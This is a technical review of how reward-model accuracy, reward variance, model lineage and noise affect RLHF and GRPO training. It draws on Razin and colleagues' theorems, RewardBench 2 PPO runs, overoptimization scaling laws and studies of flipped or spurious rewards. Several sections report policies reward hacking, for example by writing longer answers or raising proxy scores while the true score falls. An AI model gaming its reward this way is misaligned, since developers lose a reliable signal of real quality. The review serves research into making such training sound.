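A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give the policy very little to learn from. If it scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.49, the order is right, but RLOO's advantages are tiny. Razin and colleagues formalized this observation in three theorems and tested them in RLHF experiments with learned reward models.

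### Accuracy and reward variance

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Let $r_G$ be the true reward, which developers normally cannot observe, and $\mathcal{P}$ a distribution over pairs of answers to the prompt $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_x(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

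Reward variance measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own answers lie:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a policy writes each of two answers half the time. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 gives a reward variance of 0.0001, while one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.16. Both models can be 100% accurate. Zero-variance prompts, where every answer gets the same score, are the extreme case of low variance. Reward variance also depends on the policy, because answers that the policy almost never writes add almost nothing to it. A benchmark that tests reward models on a fixed set of answers therefore cannot measure reward variance.

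### The three theorems

Theorem 1 gives a minimum training time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Razin and colleagues prove that

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the starting policy, $L$ is the maximum answer length and $J$ measures how strongly the policy's outputs respond to a change in its parameters. $C$ depends only on $\gamma$ and the KL coefficient. The bound applies to gains in the true reward as well as to gains in the reward model's own score. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold.

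The first step of the proof is that low reward variance makes the gradient small. A threshold $c$ separates the answers that score within $c$ of the average from the rest. The answers near the average contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$ to the gradient. Each of the others can contribute more, but by Chebyshev's inequality the policy generates them with a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. With $c=\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$, both contributions are at most of order $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$.

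The second half of the proof shows that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly, because the variance grows no faster than a multiple of $\mathrm{Var}^{4/3}$. The variance therefore stays small for a time of order $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, during which the parameters barely move. This is only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

By Theorem 2, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The accurate model in the proof ranks all answers correctly, but its scores lie within an interval of width $1/T$. Their variance is therefore at most $1/T^2$, and the training time grows at least in proportion to $T$. The inaccurate model gives a single good answer a score of 1 and all others scores near zero, in the wrong order, so at most a fraction $2/N$ of pairs are ranked correctly, where $N$ is the number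 of possible answers. But only the good answer has a positive advantage, so its probability rises steadily. This takes time of the order of one divided by the answer's starting probability, so training can still be very slow if the initial policy rarely generates that answer.

The full theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels. It shows that accuracy alone is not enough to predict training speed, but does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

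By Theorem 3, different starting policies need different reward models to learn quickly. For example, there may be two good answers, $a$ and $b$. One reward model gives $a$ a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for $b$. A policy that often writes $a$ but almost never writes $b$ learns quickly from the first model. Under the second, nearly all its answers score −1, so the reward variance is close to zero and learning is slow. For a policy that often writes $b$ but almost never writes $a$, the result is reversed. Both policies start with the same average true reward, so the difference in speed does not come from one being better.

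All three theorems assume infinitely small learning steps and exact gradients, which average over every possible answer. Theorem 1 covers any language model that chooses tokens through a softmax, but its bound weakens if $J$ grows during training. Theorems 2 and 3 assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every answer to every prompt and so cannot generalise from one answer to a similar one. The fast cases also require a small KL coefficient.

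Some uses of a reward model avoid this problem. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. By the same reasoning, compressing the scores without changing their order would leave RAFT's fine-tuning data and DPO's preference labels unchanged.

### A comparison of six reward models

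Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They relabelled the UltraFeedback preference dataset with it, trained their own reward models on 80% of the data, and used the other 8,284 prompts for RLOO. The policy was Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm.

Five reward models differed in how much of their training data was on-policy, meaning that the starting policy had written the answers. The rest was pairs of off-policy answers from UltraFeedback. To make a sixth reward model, the team multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. This kept the ranking of answers to each prompt but removed most of the signal from that half.

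| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

On-policy accuracy is measured on pairs of answers that the starting policy wrote, and off-policy accuracy on pairs from the dataset. Of the five learned reward models, the one trained without on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy and the lowest on-policy accuracy. A benchmark of other models' answers could therefore rank the five in nearly the reverse order of their on-policy accuracy. Training with on-policy pairs also raised reward variance, probably because it taught the reward model to tell that policy's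 answers apart.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.940. An epoch here covers only half the prompts, because the training software counts answers rather than prompts and the policy wrote two answers per prompt. These figures therefore describe an early stage of training.

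The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the artificial sixth model. Only one ordering of the six models by true gain is consistent with the paper's rank correlations. In that ordering, the model with 50% on-policy pairs comes first, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the perfectly accurate low-variance model, and then the one with 0%. The highest-variance model ranked only third, and perfect accuracy on half the prompts still beat a learned model that judged the policy's answers poorly.

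In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could also raise the true reward (ArmoRM's score) faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training on a learned reward model, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward while diverging less from the starting policy. High variance can thus help a short run without making the reward model better suited to a long one.

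Four repetitions with the smaller Pythia-1B give weaker support for variance as a predictor of the gain in true reward. The last three columns show correlations with that gain.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
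| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as true reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, another normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.033 | 0.808 |

With six reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation between variance alone and true gain passes that threshold only in the first experiment. Variance predicts the rise in training reward much better, and that rise is closer to the subject of Theorem 1. In the third experiment, the five learned models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance could do little to distinguish them.

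Another limitation is that ArmoRM, a learned reward model, stood in for the true reward. It supplied both the training labels and the final measure of quality, so if it has a bias toward long answers, for example, longer answers would count as real improvement. Its labels are also more consistent than those of human annotators. The fourth experiment used a different model as the true reward, but that was also a learned reward model.

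### Four public reward models and several policies

To test Theorem 3, Razin and colleagues trained several policies on four public reward models. Their scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, ranged from 65.4 for RM-Gemma (2 billion parameters) and 74.5 for RM-Tulu (8 billion) to 88.4 for GRM-Gemma (2 billion) and 90.9 for GRM-Llama (3 billion). The table shows the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs.

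| Policy and algorithm | GRM-Llama | GRM-Gemma | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

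With RLOO, each of the three policies had a different best reward model, as Theorem 3 would suggest. This fits the RewardBench 2 training runs, where using a policy and reward model from different model families could hurt. But the evidence is weaker for larger policies. GRM-Llama gave the highest average gain for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, although for one of them the differences were within the spread between runs.

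RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training on a reward model raised that model's own score most when the model was RM-Gemma. For Llama-3.2-1B trained with RLOO, the score rose by 0.898 with RM-Gemma and 0.487 with GRM-Gemma, but the true reward, measured by ArmoRM, rose by 0.274 with RM-Gemma and 0.280 with GRM-Gemma. RM-Gemma was also the least accurate on the policy's answers, so much of what the policy learned from it did not raise the true reward.

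Whether GRPO was more sensitive than RLOO to the choice of reward model depended on the policy. For Pythia-1B, GRPO's worst result was about half its best, a larger relative gap than RLOO's. For the two Llama policies, GRPO's relative gap was smaller. Which algorithm did better also depended mainly on the policy. RLOO beat GRPO with all four reward models on Pythia-1B, while GRPO beat RLOO with all four on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The comparison covers only two epochs, and each algorithm might need a different learning rate.

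### What the variance figures measure

Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale by sampling ten answers to each of 500 prompts and dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 answers. This makes the total variance 1, so the reported reward variance is the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the model trained on 100% on-policy pairs, that share is 63%, and the remaining 37% comes from differences between prompts.

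This makes the measure sensitive to the arbitrary offsets between prompts that Bradley–Terry training allows. Larger offsets lower the measured variance even if the reward gaps within each prompt are the same. RLOO removes the offsets when it computes advantages, but by then the normalisation has shrunk the gaps.

In the last Pythia-1B experiment, each reward model's scores were divided by the square root of its average within-prompt variance. This gives all six reward models the same average variance during training, and so the same variance term in Theorem 1. Yet their variance before the division still had a correlation of 0.936 with the rise in training reward. The original variance therefore seems to capture something besides the size of the gaps between scores. It may reflect how evenly the variance is spread over prompts, since the artificial model has almost none on half of them,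 or how easily the policy can learn what the reward model favours.

Multiplying the reward model's scores is not a remedy either, since it did not change the overall pattern in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. They point out that when the true gradient is small, noise may dominate an estimate made from a few samples, and larger scores amplify both the gradient and the noise.

### What GRPO's division changes

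Theorem 1 concerns the gradient of the ordinary RLHF objective, whereas GRPO divides each prompt's reward gradient by the standard deviation of its scores. For a tabular policy, Razin and colleagues prove that a prompt's gradient is no larger than that standard deviation. After the division, the upper bound is 1, however close together the scores are. If we ignore the KL penalty, GRPO with exact gradients would therefore avoid the slowdown in Theorem 2, where the scores are in the right order but close together.

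The division helps much less with Theorem 3. If the policy writes the only high-scoring answer once in a million attempts, a group of eight samples will almost never include it. All eight answers then get the same score, so GRPO has no difference between scores to enlarge.

For prompts with small but non-zero variance, noise is the main cost. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, derives a minimum for the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate on one prompt:

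$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac1K\cdot\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)]}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of sampled answers and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the noise level. Halving the reward variance doubles this minimum. On a low-variance prompt, the policy learns slowly with RLOO, while GRPO can make a full-sized update in a random direction.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides direct evidence that per-prompt normalisation is riskier in RLHF than in RLVR. It reports that, with a learned reward model, removing the division from this normalisation improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended requests, and made the answers more varied. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

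Removing the division can also do damage. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on two checkable rewards, one for calling the right software tool and one for using the right format. With GRPO, the model used the right format 76% of the time, but without the division it averaged 0% over five runs. Accuracy hardly changed, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. Ge and colleagues, whose theory also assumes checkable rewards, expect the division to help most while the prompts still differ from one another.

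Razin and colleagues' GRPO runs provide little evidence about the role of variance, because they used two answers per prompt, which fixes the size of GRPO's advantages. Apart from the KL penalty, training then depends on how often the reward model ranks the policy's own answers correctly.

RM-Gemma's score still rose the most in these runs. On Llama-3.2-1B it gained 1.028, twice GRM-Gemma's 0.514, and larger gaps cannot have sped up the training. Part of the difference comes from the units, since the same improvement in rank raises the score more when scores are more spread out. But the standard deviations within prompts differ by only about 13%, so a more likely explanation is that RM-Gemma rewards some feature that the policy can easily produce more of.

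### When high variance leads to a mediocre answer

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on reasoning about images and text, gives a bound in the opposite direction from Theorem 1. It proves that the expected gain from one small REINFORCE step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least a constant $c_{\min}$ times the variance, which is already most of the conclusion. For a tabular policy, this constant is at most the probability of the most likely answer. That probability is tiny for long answers, so the guarantee depends on how much a real network generalises between answers.

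A step that increases reward may also lead training to stall later. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same Princeton group, shows that a reward model with lower starting variance can train a policy faster. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.8 with probability 94%, bad answers worth −1 with probability 6%, and the best answer, worth 1, once in ten million attempts. The variance under the true reward is about 0.18. The mediocre answer scores above the average of 0.69, and because it is so common, it gains probability far faster than the best one. Soon nearly every answer is worth 0.8, the variance collapses and learning stalls.

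If a reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, the starting variance drops to 0.0000004, but only the best answer has a positive advantage, so the policy moves directly towards it. If $p$ is the best answer's starting probability, the training time grows no faster than $p^{-1}$ with the mistake and at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ without it. As $p$ shrinks, the difference in time becomes arbitrarily large, but the ratio grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is about 3.5 when $p$ is one in ten million. The theorem covers a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that have nothing in common. Rewarding the mediocre answer can help if it resembles the best one.

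Shang and colleagues also tested the idea with checkable rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could then work better, though in some cases only half credit succeeded.

For RLHF, they propose an accuracy measure that ignores a ranking mistake if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the policy's average, since such an answer is unlikely to gain probability. They trained four policies with RLOO on each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted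 the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. A developer choosing between reward models would therefore learn more from short training runs with the intended policy than from accuracy scores, as long as something other than the reward model is used to judge the results.

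## Experiments that replace or corrupt the reward model

The most direct way to measure sensitivity to the reward model is to swap it while keeping the starting policy, prompts and algorithm fixed. Malik and colleagues did this for RewardBench 2, using PPO with 17 reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and used prompts from the preference data released with that model. They scored each trained policy by its average on nine benchmark tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a published DPO model trained on the same preference data scored 60.3.

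### Seventeen reward models, one starting policy

The table sorts the reward models by starting model and training data. "Tulu lineage" means the reward model started from some version of Tulu 3 8B. The best-of-16 column averages a different set of tasks, so its absolute scores are not comparable with those in the PPO column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
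| Tulu lineage, data include Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, some preference labels flipped on purpose | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, Skywork preferences only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, with no visible effect on PPO results, which span only 1.2 points. Their benchmark scores correlate at 0.71 with best-of-16 results and at −0.26 with PPO results. Two of the nine came from the same training recipe, and the policies trained on them scored 59.5 and 60.3. That 0.8-point difference suggests that most of the 1.2-point range could be variation between runs.

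The way these results were reported limits what the flatness shows. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run over several hyperparameter settings, which hides any decline from reward hacking later in training. A developer without a benchmark for the quality they care about cannot pick that checkpoint. Averaging over nine tasks can also hide gains on one task that cancel losses on another.

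Accuracy did matter among the lowest-scoring reward models. On most of RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. Training with a reward model that scored 22.1 left the policy almost unchanged, at 54.2. A reward model that scored 6.1 had learned to prefer bad answers, and even the best policy checkpoint trained with it fell to 38.0.

Each of the five mismatched reward models beat most of the nine on the benchmark but produced a worse policy than any of them. The cleanest comparison changes only the base of the reward model and keeps the preference data and training settings fixed. With both preference datasets, a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT produced a policy that scored 60.4, while two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8. The 55.8 is about the same as the score obtained with a reward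 model trained on partly flipped labels.

This mismatch is narrower than the phrase "different model family" suggests, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training. The reward model also does not have to start from the exact policy. Policies scored 59.8 and 59.9 when trained with two reward models that started from the final version of Tulu 3 8B, which had gone through DPO and reinforcement learning.

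The effect of the training data was smaller. Reward models trained only on the Skywork preferences had not seen prompts like the Tulu prompts they scored, and they brought the policy to 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this effect to the difference in prompts. But the Tulu preference data also contain answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so leaving out these data also removes on-policy answers. Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that on-policy answers alone can help early in training, and the RewardBench 2 comparison cannot separate the two causes.

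### Why selection and training disagree

Benchmark scores predicted best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations, covering maths, code, factual questions and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The average quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. Stronger generators were unsuitable because so many of their 16 answers were correct that the choice hardly mattered.

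The best-of-16 answers were generated by the same model that PPO started from. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct were the best of the 17 at choosing among these answers, yet PPO training with them went badly. The cause must have been the training process or answers that the policy began to generate during it, rather than poor scoring of the starting policy's usual output.

With selection, the reward model mostly scores answers the policy already tends to write. If the policy writes an answer with probability $p$, best-of-16 returns it with probability at most $16p$, because the answer must be among the 16 samples. A strange answer that the reward model overrates, but that the policy writes only once in a million attempts, therefore has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of being returned. Training has no such limit, because each time that answer or a similar one appears and scores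 well, the policy becomes more likely to write it again.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the resulting pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges and called it the gold reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy's score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the change in gold score fitted

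$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each method and reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies reached higher peaks. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, since it did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance.

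Under the second formula, two reward models can give the same gain when the policy has moved only a little and very different gains when it has moved further, so a test limited to small moves cannot distinguish them. For example, if $a = 1$ for both models and $b$ is 0.2 for one and 0.3 for the other, both give a gain of 1 at $d = 1$, where the logarithm is zero. At $d = 10$ the gains are 5.4 and 3.1, and at $d = 30$ they are 9.6 and −0.6.

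Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared three proxy reward models under best-of-N and PPO. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the proxies had 3 billion parameters, and the gold judge was a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Several people had labelled each comparison in the proxies' training data. One proxy was a Bradley–Terry model that learned the share of labellers who preferred each answer, another learned only the majority vote, and the third predicted a mean and a variance for each answer's score. The three performed about equally in best-of-N, but under PPO the policies trained with the majority-vote and variance models soon got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

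The majority-vote model was the more accurate of the two Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench, at 75.9% against 71.7%. It also produced wider reward gaps between answers, because it treated a narrow majority like a unanimous one. The size of these gaps doesn't affect best-of-N, but in PPO wider gaps weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Some of the decline may therefore come from the larger reward scale, which a larger penalty coefficient could correct.

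Scale might also explain the lineage result. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with Llama-based reward models at a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and still found the gap. The lower coefficient weakens the penalty, so this does not test whether the policy had drifted too far. PPO's critic is another possible explanation, since developers often initialise it from the reward model. An algorithm without a critic might be less affected by a mismatch.

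A third candidate is that reward models favour their own base models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or that model's relatives, higher than the other groups did. The bias was slight but held when they separated the reward models by training data. A policy trained on a Llama-based reward model might therefore get some of its reward by imitating Llama 3.1 Instruct. It is unknown whether this lowers benchmark scores, and it may not, since Llama 3.1 Instruct is a capable model.

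The PPO runs covered only a small range of mismatches between policy and reward model. PPO is awkward to implement when the two split text into different tokens, so Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared Tulu's tokeniser. This excluded reward models built on Qwen, for example, although some of those were among their best scorers on maths. Larger differences in lineage could do more or less damage than those tested.

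### Larger reward models and different kinds of reward

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on human-preference tasks and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with the same recipe. The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the corrected score was much lower than the uncorrected one, and the training curves showed the policy earning reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed far steadier with the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

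The reward model also affected performance on tasks it was not meant to improve. Accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, was about 3 points higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest. On coding benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1 point. RewardBench scores again predicted results only roughly. Wang and colleagues suspect that among reward models scoring above 90 on this older benchmark, the difference that matters is how easily they can be hacked rather than how they score.

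The reward model also determined which version of the algorithm worked. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training that averaged the loss over all tokens in a batch reached its best checkpoint at step 350 and later collapsed. When the loss was averaged within each answer first, so that long answers carried no extra weight, the best checkpoint came at step 550. Wang and colleagues then normalised the scores within each prompt and passed them through a tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1, and the best checkpoint came at step 950.

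That last change raised the plain ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8, so at least part of the gain from the longer run seems to come from style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a stronger policy, dropping both these measures and the KL penalty did no harm. The style-corrected score was 89.4 without them and 89.1 with them, and AIME25 accuracy was 75.0 without them and 73.8 with them. One version of the algorithm therefore looks unstable with the small reward model, but the two versions perform almost the same with the large one.

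*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early study that varied the components of preference training one at a time, had found a similar split between maths and other subjects. Larger reward models raised maths scores by up to 5 points but brought very little gain elsewhere. Better preference data mattered most, followed by the choice of PPO over DPO, then the reward model, and last the prompts used to train the policy. The newer RewardBench 2 runs qualify that order, because a badly matched reward model removed nearly all of PPO's improvement over the starting policy. That loss is larger than the difference *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found between the two algorithms.

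The kind of reward model can matter as well as its size. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained policies with GRPO on two learned reward models. One was a scalar model from Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B. The other was their own generative model, built on Qwen3-8B, which writes criteria for each request and grades the answer against them. The Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench (92.5 vs. 84.3), but the generative model scored higher on RM-Bench (78.7 vs. 70.1), which tests whether style misleads a reward model.

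| Policy | Test | Before training | Skywork reward | Generative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | IFEval | 40.1 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | InfoBench | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | IFEval | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | InfoBench | 86.7 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

Both tests measure how well a model follows instructions. The policy trained with the generative reward model scored higher every time, by up to 5.6 points for the weaker policy and at most 1.4 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. However, the policies were all Qwen models, so the generative reward model had the advantage of a related base. Jian and colleagues acknowledge this confounder. To address it, they trained scalar reward models on Qwen3 with the same data as their generative models and compared the two types in best-of-8 selection, where the generative models won most comparisons.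 Given the RewardBench 2 results, success in selection is weak evidence about training, so it remains unclear how much model family affected the GRPO runs.

The Skywork model improved every Qwen policy in these runs, even though it came from another family. A lineage mismatch therefore does not always cancel most of the benefit, although it did in the RewardBench 2 runs.

Jian and colleagues also compared learned rewards with a rule that checked the final answer to maths problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 90.0% to 95.0% with the rule, 93.6% with the Skywork model and 95.2% with the generative model. On the easier GSM8K problems, the rule came last at 90.6%, behind Skywork at 93.7% and the generative model at 94.3%. These figures all come from step 96 of training, so they reflect early learning speed more than the accuracy each reward eventually produces. It is still notable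 that a reward model trained on preferences could match an exact check so closely.

Some rewards fall between the two types. Wang and colleagues trained a model to repair software without running its code, comparing each proposed fix with one written by a person. One reward measured how much the text of the two fixes overlapped, and the other was a language model's estimate of whether they meant the same thing. The 14-billion-parameter policy's success rate rose from 38.8% to 41.2% with the text measure and to 42.3% with the language model. Training with either reward added more than two points, and using the language model instead of the text measure added about one more.

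### Random noise in a learned reward

Adding noise to a reward model's scores changes one thing by a known amount, whereas replacing the model changes many things at once. Ahmadian and colleagues trained policies with RLOO and RAFT after adding normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5, to every score from a learned reward model. The score measured without the noise fell for both algorithms, and it fell far more for RAFT at the two higher noise levels.

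These are large amounts of noise. On one of the paper's dialogue tasks, the scores of answers from policies trained with RLOO and RAFT had a variance of about 3, or a standard deviation of roughly 1.7.

An example with two answers shows why noise hurts RAFT. Suppose answer $a$ has a true reward 1 higher than answer $b$. RLOO gives $a$ an advantage of $r_a - r_b$. Zero-mean noise makes the individual updates erratic but doesn't change their mean, because the advantage still averages 1. RAFT keeps whichever answer scores higher, so it picks the right one 76% of the time at a noise level of 1, 59% at 3 and 56% at 5.

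Writing $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the directions that make each answer more probable, RAFT's update when $a$ wins is

$$u_a = \tfrac12\,(u_a - u_b) + \tfrac12\,(u_a + u_b)$$

The first term moves the policy from the loser towards the winner and is exactly half of GRPO's update for the same pair. The second term makes both answers more probable regardless of their scores, so it does not help the policy learn which answer is better. As noise grows, the average of the first term shrinks to 52% of its noiseless size at a noise level of 1 and 11% at a level of 5, while the second term stays the same size.

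Ahmadian and colleagues did not include GRPO in this test. By the same arithmetic, GRPO with two answers would withstand the noise almost as well as RLOO. At a noise level of 5, the average useful advantage divided by its random variation is 0.11 for GRPO and 0.14 for RLOO. The two-answer case does not capture the main weakness of per-prompt normalisation, which is that it gives extra weight to prompts whose answers barely differ.

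RAFT was also more sensitive than RLOO to the KL penalty in these experiments, because a penalty included in the reward can change which answer ranks first. At coefficients of 0.25 and above, RAFT received less reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference model.

Random noise favours no type of answer, so a long enough run averages it out. But the errors of a real reward model are systematic, so more training strengthens their effect. Ahmadian and colleagues measured success with the original reward model and left over-optimisation to later work. Their result shows that RLOO is more robust than RAFT to unsystematic errors, but not which of the two is more resistant to reward hacking.

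Corruption can also enter through the preference labels. Jian and colleagues flipped random labels before training reward models. The Bradley–Terry model's peak accuracy declined steadily with 10% and 20% of labels flipped, while their generative model peaked slightly higher than it had with clean labels. With half flipped, the labels carry no information, and the Bradley–Terry model dropped to chance. The generative model fell at first but recovered, presumably because it relied on what it had learned in supervised fine-tuning. Jian and colleagues trained no policies on these corrupted reward models, so the three flipped-label reward models of Malik and colleagues are more useful evidence of how label corruption affects policies.

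### Flipped and random rewards for checkable answers

When answers can be checked, an experimenter knows the correct reward and can corrupt it precisely. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen2.5-7B on maths. Accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, and it reached 75% with clean rewards.

The mean of the corrupted reward explains how this is possible. If a right answer deserves $r=1$, a wrong one $r=0$, and each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the average reward is

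$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

When 40% of rewards are flipped at random, right answers receive the reward 60% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time. The average RLOO update keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its size, so recovering the same precision by averaging takes about 25 times as many samples. At a 50% flip rate the average update is zero, and above 50% it reverses direction.

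Flips also turn zero-variance prompts into a source of noise. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong and each reward flips separately with probability 0.4, the rewards will be mixed 98% of the time, and GRPO will make a full-sized update in a random direction. Filters that remove zero-variance prompts would miss these prompts.

A final loss of only 3 points is surprising given how much precision the flips remove. Qwen2.5-7B had seen a great deal of mathematics before this training, so its rise from just 5% to 72% probably consists largely of learning to use existing knowledge and present answers properly. A weak signal may be enough for that. Consistent with this, Lv and colleagues found that the model still reached more than 70% when they rewarded only typical reasoning phrases and ignored whether the answer was right.

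In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using rewards unrelated to correctness, and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

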